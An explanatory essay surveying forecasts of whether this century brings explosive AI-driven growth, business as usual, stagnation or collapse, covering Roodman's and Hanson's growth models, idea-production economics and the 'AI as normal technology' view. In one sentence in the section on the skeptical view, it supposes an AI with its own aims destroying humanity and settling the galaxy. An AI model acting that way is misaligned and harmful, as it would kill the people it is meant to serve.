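# Will this century bring transformative change? The main views of humanity's future and the evidence for each

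## The question and the main answers

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the car and the computer. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. People who study the long-term future disagree about whether the rest of this century will bring similar growth. Some expect growth and technological progress to speed up so much that the change will rival the industrial revolution, most likely because of artificial intelligence. Others expect growth to continue at the old rate, to fade away, or to end in a catastrophe. They also disagree about whether humanity will ever settle the galaxy, which is a partly separate question.

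In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published a chart that covers most of the dispute about growth. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots US output per person from 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four lines. The first continues the trend of about 1.9% a year. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which makes output per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher than the trend would. The other two show extreme outcomes in which machines surpass human intelligence and end either scarcity or humanity. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

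Estimates have not converged since. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, note that published figures for AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and their extreme one lifts growth to 15% a year. They assign no probability to either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Chad Jones, a Stanford growth economist and co-author of the working paper, considers it possible that AI will dramatically accelerate growth, but also that it will be merely the latest in a line of great inventions that each kept growth from slowing down. Bayesian Investor, in the more optimistic blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% growth by 2040, while the fastest scenario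 in Jones's modelling reaches 13%.

### Two questions, one with a deadline

People discussing humanity's future often confuse the question of what will happen by 2100 with the question of what will happen at any point in the future, in particular whether humanity, or anything descended from it, will spread through the galaxy.

The answer can depend on the deadline, even when beliefs about what machines can do stay the same. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, another economist, have simulated how AI would affect growth if some tasks long resist automation. According to a summary of the work from Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, AI may bring explosive growth "but with a 75-year delay". Counted from 2026, that delay ends in 2101. Someone who took that figure literally would have to answer "no" for this century, even though they expected explosive growth at the start of the next.

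Most of the names for the answers come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who in 2021 published a series of essays on the idea that this may be the most important century in history. In *This Can't Go On*, he uses "business as usual" for the world most people are used to, in which the economy grows by a few percent a year and people can usually take a few years to adapt to something new. The business-as-usual view is that this will last through the century. Karnofsky names three ways it could end. In an explosion, growth accelerates until the world economy doubles every year or faster. In stagnation, growth fades towards zero without any disaster, and people argue over how to divide a fixed stock of wealth. In a collapse, a global catastrophe either kills everyone or damages civilization so badly that it never regains today's growth.

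In this debate, transformative change means a change in the human condition at least as large as the one that agriculture or the industrial revolution brought. The change can be good or bad, so both explosive growth and extinction would qualify. Business as usual would not, even though it would make people much richer.

### What growth rates add up to

An economy that grows at a rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times as large as it began. At 2% a year, the economy would be 1.02⁷⁴, or about 4.3, times as large in 2100 as in 2026. At 3% it would be about 8.9 times as large, so one extra percentage point more than doubles the final size. The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, about ten times today's world rate. At 30%, the economy would be 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as large after ten years, which is more growth than 2% or 3% a year would produce by 2100.

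Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, one growing 3% in a little over 23, and one growing 30% in under three.

The 30% figure rests on an analogy with the past. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the researcher Tom Davidson observes that the Industrial Revolution raised typical growth from 0.3% to 3% a year, and believes AI will bring another tenfold increase. Others set a lower threshold. *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, equates a speed-up on the scale of the Industrial Revolution with a world economy that doubles every five years or less. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, the same rate as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. One writer's forecast of "transformative" growth may therefore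 be half of another's.

Growth figures also depend on whose growth they describe. The 2% for the United States is growth in income per person in a rich country. World output grows faster, partly because the population rises and partly because poor countries can copy what rich ones have already worked out. Growth in the richest economies, which have nobody to copy, is called frontier growth, and Karnofsky puts it at about 2% a year for total output. Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in output over a century. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) extrapolated the pace of the previous half century and got a world almost 50 times richer by 2100. He was working from 2007, so the figure implies growth of a little over 4% a year and doesn't assume an explosion in growth.

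No growth rate can continue forever, including today's 2% a year. Karnofsky calculates that another 8,200 years at that rate would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He grants that this is imaginable but would not bet on it. At 100% a year, the economy would reach the same limit in about 250 years. So although business as usual is a sensible forecast through 2100, it would be very odd to expect it to continue for the whole future.

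### Not yet, or never

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky adds two more labels for answers to the open-ended question. He argues that there is a good chance of a productivity explosion by 2100, which could soon enable our civilization to send spacecraft across the galaxy and build lasting settlements there. He calls a view "conservative" if it accepts that such technology will come but expects it to take far longer, perhaps 500 years. In a more extreme version, progress stagnates, civilizations fall and rise many times, and the ability to settle the galaxy arrives after 100,000 years. A view is "skeptical" if it holds that the settlement will never happen, whether because it is impossible, because nobody wants it enough, because humanity dies out first, or for some other reason. Both labels describe a view's distance from Karnofsky's own position and have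 nothing to do with party politics.

The conservative answer is that transformative change will come eventually, but not by 2100, and the skeptical answer is that it will never come. Someone who expects business as usual until 2100, with 2% growth, could hold either view.

Someone who doubts that humanity will ever settle the galaxy can still expect transformative change this century. AI could multiply output a thousandfold before 2100 even if civilization never reaches another star, either because the distances are too great or because people prefer to stay home. Even Karnofsky puts the combined probability of the reasons humanity might never spread through the galaxy at more than 50%, and objects only to treating them as overwhelmingly likely. The two questions are still connected, since explosive growth would bring the technology for space travel much sooner.

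The skeptical view requires that neither humanity nor any successor, including machines, ever spreads through the galaxy. If an AI with its own aims destroyed humanity and then spread through the galaxy, the skeptical view would still be wrong, because a galactic civilization would have originated on Earth.

### Bostrom's four families of scenarios

Bostrom's scheme is older than Karnofsky's and has no date attached. He sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

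Bostrom defines extinction as humanity dying out within something like 100,000 years without any meaningful continuation, so a species that turned into something else would not count. In recurrent collapse, global civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. For this to go on indefinitely, the cause must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but too weak to kill off the species, and Bostrom doubts that this balance could last. In a plateau, technology either stays near its present level or climbs somewhat higher and then stops for good, which he also finds unlikely.

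Posthumanity is the family that needs the most explaining. It does not require anyone to alter human biology. Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion
- life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's highest human level by more than two standard deviations
- the power, for most people most of the time, to decide almost entirely what their senses take in
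- psychological suffering as a rare occurrence
- any other change of comparable depth.

Bostrom admits that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary. Humanity could reach such a condition by slow growth over a very long time or in one abrupt burst, and he calls the idea of an abrupt burst the singularity hypothesis. Its proponents usually also believe that the burst will come within a few decades, but Bostrom points out that this is a separate claim. Someone could hold the conservative view about dates and expect the change in 2500, yet still think it will take only a few years.

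This scheme has no separate family for business as usual, because the four families describe long-run outcomes and business as usual describes a period along the way. It has none for space expansion either, since a trillion people with 500-year lives would be posthuman even if they all lived around the Sun. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum and colleagues, 2019) gives each its own category. It distinguishes trajectories on which civilization stays broadly as it is, suffers catastrophe, undergoes a radical technological transformation, or expands into the cosmos. Like Bostrom, Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future.

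Pairing the answers for 2100 with the answers for all time gives eight combinations, which include Bostrom's families. Some cells could hold more than one outcome, and the entries shown are the most natural ones.

| By 2100 | The galaxy is eventually settled | The galaxy is never settled |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Posthumanity by the abrupt route, with settlement soon afterwards | Posthumanity that stays near home, or extinction after the explosion |
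| Business as usual | The conservative view in its 500-year form | A later plateau, a later extinction, or posthumanity near home |
| Stagnation | The conservative view, with a long pause before growth resumes | A permanent plateau |
| Collapse | The conservative view in its 100,000-year form, in which survivors rebuild | Extinction without a successor, or recurrent collapse |

### Degrees of belief

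Most people who have thought about the table would divide their confidence among several cells. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A person's credences in the four outcomes for 2100, plus a share for anything the four leave out, should add up to 1. Bostrom defends long-range forecasting on this basis. He argues that nobody can say which future will happen, but that the future is predictable to the extent that there are grounds for giving one scenario more credence than another, or for criticising someone else's credences as unreasonable.

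Credences should change in response to evidence. The prior is the credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

Suppose someone gives the explosion view a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1:4 (all numbers here are invented). World output then grows by 6% a year for several years, which they judge six times as probable if the explosion view is true as if it is false. Their odds become 6:4, and their posterior is 0.6. A second person judges the evidence the same way but started with a prior of 0.01, because a century so unlike all others seemed very improbable to them. Their odds rise from 1:99 to 6:99, and their posterior is just under 0.06. The two still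 disagree because their priors differ, even though they agree about the growth figures. More data of the same kind would eventually bring their credences together.

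## The view that growth will accelerate sharply this century

People who expect explosive growth usually begin with the fact that growth of 3% or 4% a year is a recent development. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, an Open Philanthropy paper, Roodman (2020) compiled estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For the earliest date, he multiplied a population of 4 million by $400 a head, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence, and got $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion. This table shows the average growth rates calculated from his figures.

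| Period | Growth of world output per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 22 years |
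| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

Growth stayed below 1% a year until the second half of the nineteenth century. Output grew a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, whereas someone in 1820 who projected the growth of the previous three centuries forward would have expected it only to double by about 2040. But growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five millennia before it, and slower after 1973 than during the postwar boom.

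Karnofsky draws two charts from the same data. The chart starting in 1950 shows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which most people would extend. The chart starting in 5000 BCE shows a line that keeps getting steeper until it is almost vertical. He thinks scientific progress would look much the same if anyone could chart it, and offers Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* as a rough check. The book starts in 4 million BCE, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He admits that reference books may give more space to the recent past, so the page count is only weak evidence.

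### Roodman's curve

If an economy grows exponentially, its doubling time never changes. World output has behaved differently, and Roodman describes it with an equation that makes growth depend on size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows exponentially at rate s. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster.

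If B = 1, doubling the economy also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and so on. The sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … never exceeds 80, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 80 years, and the equation gives infinite output at the end of that period. A smaller positive B delays that date but doesn't eliminate it. With Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The doubling times are then roughly 40, 27, 19, 13 and so on, which add up to about 126 years.

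In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) interprets the choice of day as a joke. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman added continual random shocks to the model. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes later. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE and then ran it forward from that date many times. In one of 20 simulated histories the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date of the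 explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

A probability that small assumes the equation is correct, but the equation must be wrong near the end of the curve, since output cannot become infinite. Even before then, the curve has world output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

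Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation has begun to matter, such as the time new inventions take to spread, the energy and natural resources that production uses up, or the way people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added depletable natural resources to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks a crash is also possible.

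The predicted date deserves less trust than the general shape. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047, so the explosion was about three decades away both times. Other choices about which observations to include gave medians from 2041 to 2073, and a rival series for output that also stops in 2000 gave 2022. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had estimated 2052, give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Roodman's estimates for s and B also imply, leaving the shocks aside, that the world economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but in his series it grew by 2.9%.

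### Hanson's growth modes

On Roodman's curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small fluctuations. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes them central in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). The paper describes two million years of world output as three growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

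He joins an old mode to a new one with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the two modes. With a = 1, the outputs add up. A higher value makes the transition sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The value for farming is 2.4, which fits the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The value for industry is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology in turn improved farming. On these values, farming overtook hunting around 4900 BCE, but industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020.

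The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this mode would arrive vary widely. If the industrial mode lasts only until it has multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the fourth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075, and a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans gives 2120.

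In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century. He later restated the forecast in *Testing My Growth Model*. He expects that within a century or so, the economy will take less than five years to shift to doubling every month or faster.

The obvious weakness is that the forecast extrapolates from two transitions. Hanson tested his approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting twentieth-century growth. A version that adds four growth modes together predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, but the three-mode version he prefers predicted only 22-fold.

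The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also hard to reconcile with past growth. It implies growth of about 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was in the middle of a long transition. If the industrial mode were still becoming more dominant, growth should have been picking up, but in Roodman's series output took 19 years to double after 2000.

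### Output, people and ideas

Roodman's curve and Hanson's modes would be weak evidence without a reason why growth should speed up. Most economists who have tried to explain the acceleration attribute it to ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plot of land. Every farmer can use a better plough design, for example.

In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Investment is now four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold to 36. One more round would bring each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output could not accelerate like this if technology stood still, or grew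 at a fixed rate whatever people invested.

The example is too generous, because doubling the investment in research rarely doubles the results. Growth economists usually write the production of ideas like this:

new ideas = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, θ is a constant, and A is the stock of existing ideas, which economists measure by total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they find. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biology, and negative if the easy discoveries came first and left only hard ones.

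Dividing by A turns the equation into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate. Growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising to match. When top and bottom grow at the same rate, the equation gives:

growth rate of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of R

Suppose λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, which are invented but reasonable-looking values. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is then 1.6, so if research effort grows by 1% a year, productivity grows by 1.6% a year. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, the ratio is 0.5, and the same growth in research effort raises productivity by 0.5% a year. Productivity growth is steady in both cases. A country can raise its research effort for a while by making more of its people researchers, but eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

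For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to have more ideas. Tom Davidson, whose comparison with the Industrial Revolution supplied the 30% threshold for explosive growth, uses this link between output and population to explain why growth accelerated in the past and why it later stopped accelerating. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argues that models with diminishing returns to research produce accelerating growth when higher output raises the population, but give no reason to expect acceleration once that link breaks. The link has broken, since people in rich countries now have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did.

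### When machines do the research

AI could restore the link by letting output buy researchers directly. The simplest version assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Better ideas include better software, so suppose that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and putting that into the equation for growth gives:

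growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ+φ−1)

This has the same form as Roodman's equation, with λ+φ−1 in place of B. Growth accelerates if λ+φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. With the values that gave a ratio of 1.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23%. The doubling times shrink and add up to a finite number of years, as in the sequence that starts with 40 years. With the values that gave a ratio of 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so progress keeps slowing even though the machines do all the research. At a ratio of exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.

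So automating research doesn't guarantee an explosion, even in theory. But the test is strict because it assumes a fixed number of computers. If AI and robots can also build more computers and robots, research effort grows faster than A, and growth can accelerate at a lower ratio. Roodman makes a similar point about the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Growth in total output can speed up even as research becomes less productive, if the combined returns to all inputs are high enough.

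*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls this kind of result an artefact of the mathematics. In its account, AI that can do every human job removes labour from the equation, so output depends only on things that output itself can buy. Whether growth explodes then depends on a single exponent. If it is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to an ordinary rate, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. Economists call such a dividing line a knife edge, and the critique argues that Davidson's explosive growth is a trivial consequence of it.

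The objection is fair on the evidence, since nobody has observed an economy without human labour and so nobody has measured the exponent. But the same mathematics also creates a problem for the business-as-usual view. Roodman shows that if all inputs depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Economists get steady growth by assuming that something important, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If machines replaced people, population growth could no longer supply that constant rate, and an exponent of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence. With any other exponent, growth would either speed up or slow down.

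Both outcomes assume that machines can do every task. If some essential tasks still need people, they may slow the whole economy, however fast the rest of it improves.

### From automated science to technological maturity

Karnofsky bases his case for this century on the same feedback. He thinks people could develop AI before 2100 that can do the work humans do to advance science and technology. Unlike a human scientist, such an AI could be copied as many times as the available computers allow. The number of minds doing research would then grow far faster than any population ever has, and he expects a productivity explosion to follow.

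Karnofsky's argument does not depend on today's approach to AI. In *This Can't Go On*, he says that any technology for copying human minds, or something that serves the same purpose, could sharply accelerate growth. One candidate is "digital people," his term for detailed computer simulations of human minds.

The explosion would have to be short, because an economy that doubled every month would reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within 20 years. By then civilization would have reached what Karnofsky calls technological maturity, and could begin to settle the galaxy with spacecraft that mine other planets and build robots and computers there. Karnofsky says whoever ran the expansion might be able to fix the values of the settlements more or less permanently. This is why he thinks this century could be the most important one, even though filling the galaxy would take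 far longer.

Some people who expect explosive growth don't think research will drive it. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at the institute Epoch AI, said they expected most of AI's economic effect to come from ordinary work across the whole economy, such as manufacturing, resource extraction and routine maintenance. Research employs few people, and Erdil compared mathematics to one input in a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks.

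Ordinary work includes physical jobs, so a growth explosion that depended on automating it would also need capable robots and might come later than one that started in AI-run laboratories. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything and cheap to run would lift growth above 30% a year.

### Davidson's report

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks whether growth of world output could exceed 30% a year by 2100. Open Philanthropy was estimating how soon transformative AI might arrive, to help it choose between causes, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the probability at about 80% by 2100 in a draft report. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, which is very close to explosive growth. Davidson took up the question because such a high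 probability needed checking against what economists know about growth.

Besides explaining the record through population and fertility, Davidson makes an argument about AI. Standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour, according to the summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). More capital then produces more output, which can be invested in more capital, and a shortage of workers doesn't slow growth.

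He also argues that someone who distrusts every model of why growth accelerated or why it later levelled off should still give some probability to another acceleration, because the pace of growth has risen greatly over history.

The argument from ignorance is hard to reject, but someone who fully accepts it could still put the probability of explosive growth at 2% or at 50%. The argument about AI could support a much higher probability, but only for someone who already expects machines to replace nearly all human labour before 2100.

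### Can anyone trust the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, doubts that the data are good enough to show whether growth was accelerating in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution. He raises this doubt in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Rome and ancient China held censuses, but for most places and periods historians rely on much weaker evidence. They have often copied or adjusted one another's figures, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. To fill gaps in the income figures before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person had risen along with population. He also used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for population in 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

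Errors of that size can determine whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.073% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.083% a year from then until 1500, a slight acceleration. If output in 1 CE was 50% higher than he thought, which the evidence also allows, the rates become 0.081% and 0.056%, and growth slowed down instead.

Roodman tested his result by scaling all the old figures up or down, with the largest corrections for the earliest dates. The median date of the explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test assumes that historians erred in the same direction everywhere, so it shows little about what would happen if one figure were too high and the next too low. His result is probably robust anyway, because almost any plausible figures for the ancient world leave growth far below 1% a year, and the modern rise therefore dominates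 the fit. That supports the claim that growth is much faster than it used to be, but not that it was already speeding up before 1500.

### A smooth curve or separate revolutions

A curve also suggests that a single process has driven growth throughout. Garfinkel doubts that a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of such varied history. He regards Hanson's three modes as the neatest alternative. Another possibility is that growth slowed within each era until some breakthrough started the next. He thinks the most likely alternative is that growth followed no clear pattern within each era, with only a rough upper limit on how fast people could grow their economy.

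Roodman's own tests give Garfinkel some support. For *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the runs. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included early industrial growth. Three such results in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern.

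In his reply under the post, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But he objects that Garfinkel mostly argues against B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to output, even though the curve still goes to infinity at any B above 0. He also points out that separate revolutions don't guarantee a calmer future, since Hanson starts from them and forecasts an economy that doubles within weeks.

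In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Karnofsky similarly reasons that if industry was a fundamentally new mode of growth, it is natural to ask whether a still faster one could follow.

Another participant in the forum discussion describes how a new mode of growth could seem to appear suddenly even if it had been growing steadily. Suppose the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. While it is tiny, it hardly affects total growth. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. Farming may have overtaken hunting in a similar way, though much more slowly. If new modes emerge like this, decades of steady growth in total output are weak evidence against an explosion, and the growth of the automated sector would be more informative.

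How strongly the historical record supports a future acceleration depends on whether past growth followed a curve or came in separate revolutions. On Roodman's curve, acceleration is normal and needs no special cause. If history consists of separate revolutions, the next one requires a specific new technology, and there are only two earlier cases from which to judge how often that happens.

### The end of acceleration

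Growth has also stopped accelerating. World output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973 and has grown more slowly since. In Roodman's tests, output from 1960 onwards falls progressively lower within the range his model predicts. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds an even steeper pattern than his, in which world output rose with the square of population, but it covers only the years up to 1973 and so leaves out the decades that fit worst.

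The usual explanation is the fall in fertility. Davidson thinks this answers the objection, because falling fertility broke the link between output and population. But if the old feedback ran through population, nobody can simply extend Roodman's curve to 2047, because the process behind it has ended. If so, the record shows that growth can accelerate when output creates more researchers. Whether growth accelerates again before 2100 depends on whether AI can take the place of human researchers.

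Falling fertility may not fully explain the steady growth of the past two centuries. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person remained steady. A rising share of people in research could have made up the difference, but that share cannot rise forever. Roodman knows of no theory that explains two centuries of steady growth as simply as the feedback between output and ideas explains acceleration. He therefore finds it hard to rule out that the steady period is temporary and that faster or slower growth will follow.

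## The view that growth will continue at its present rate

The business-as-usual view is based on the period of steady growth that Roodman finds hard to explain. US income per person fell well below its 2% growth trend in the Great Depression, then returned to it during the Second World War and the years after. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income about twentyfold over 150 years. The American record is especially strong evidence because most of it is growth at the technological frontier.

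### Great inventions and an unchanged trend

Growth has stayed steady even though technology has changed greatly. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes Jones's list of the inventions behind the trend. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was beginning to experiment with electric lighting, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. The internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Many of these inventions affected the whole economy, and many also automated part of the work of research. As far as Jones can tell, none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

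An invention can make people much richer without permanently changing the growth rate. Suppose a technology raises output by 10% over 20 years as firms adopt it. Annual growth is almost half a percentage point higher during that time, then falls back once every firm has the technology. Output stays 10% higher than it would have been. A technology can raise the growth rate permanently only if it keeps making further improvements easier to find.

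Computing is the strongest counterexample to the idea that one fast-improving technology will speed up everything else. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, a growth rate of more than 40% a year for half a century. Over the same period, income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones attributes the gap to weak links, the tasks that computers could not take over and that limited the rest.

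Conversable Economist suggests that the extraordinary run of inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. If so, the trend is the sum of many temporary boosts that happened to overlap, and AI would be the next one. This reading supports business as usual as a best guess, but growth would slow if the next great invention came late and speed up if one invention gave as large a boost as several combined.

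Economic historians add that the boosts take a long time to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power had a smaller and slower effect than historians used to believe, with gains only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise its productivity much. The full gains also required people to reorganise their work. Workers moved into factories to use steam, and firms later redesigned their production lines for electricity and changed their administration for computers.

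The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification is a good example of a technology whose benefits came late, but he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Invention and growth are therefore only loosely linked, and an impressive new technology is weak evidence of a coming boom, even a delayed one.

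A century and a half is also a short record for a forecast to 2100. It contains only two periods as long as the 74 years that remain, both from a single country. Still, it is the best record of frontier growth available, and forecasters usually start by extending it, as Wynne and Derr did for the first line on their chart.

Projecting growth at its present rate gives only a rough estimate of future income. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it will be 4.3 times its present level in 2100, compared with 3 times at 1.5% and a little over 6 times at 2.5%. All three rates count as business as usual, so someone can be confident in the view and still be unsure by a factor of two how rich people will be. Karnofsky notes that annual growth of the world economy has generally ranged from slightly below zero to about 7%, so a single unusual year is little reason to abandon the view.

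### AI as normal technology

The record of past inventions supports the business-as-usual view only if AI resembles them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades.

They divide the path from discovery to effect into four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, laws and norms. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model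 is an invention, and a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Diffusion comes only when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
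| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An AI system may be able to do a task long before it can do it reliably. Self-driving cars took decades to become reliable. AI can pass the bar exam, but legal work is different from answering exam questions, and it is hard to rely on a system that sometimes invents court cases. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If he is right, slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers need people to use a product before they can improve it.

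AI can be adopted only as fast as people change their habits. In Narayanan's figures from 2025, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it, so the total gain was small mostly because people seldom used it.

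Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but people may be slow to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

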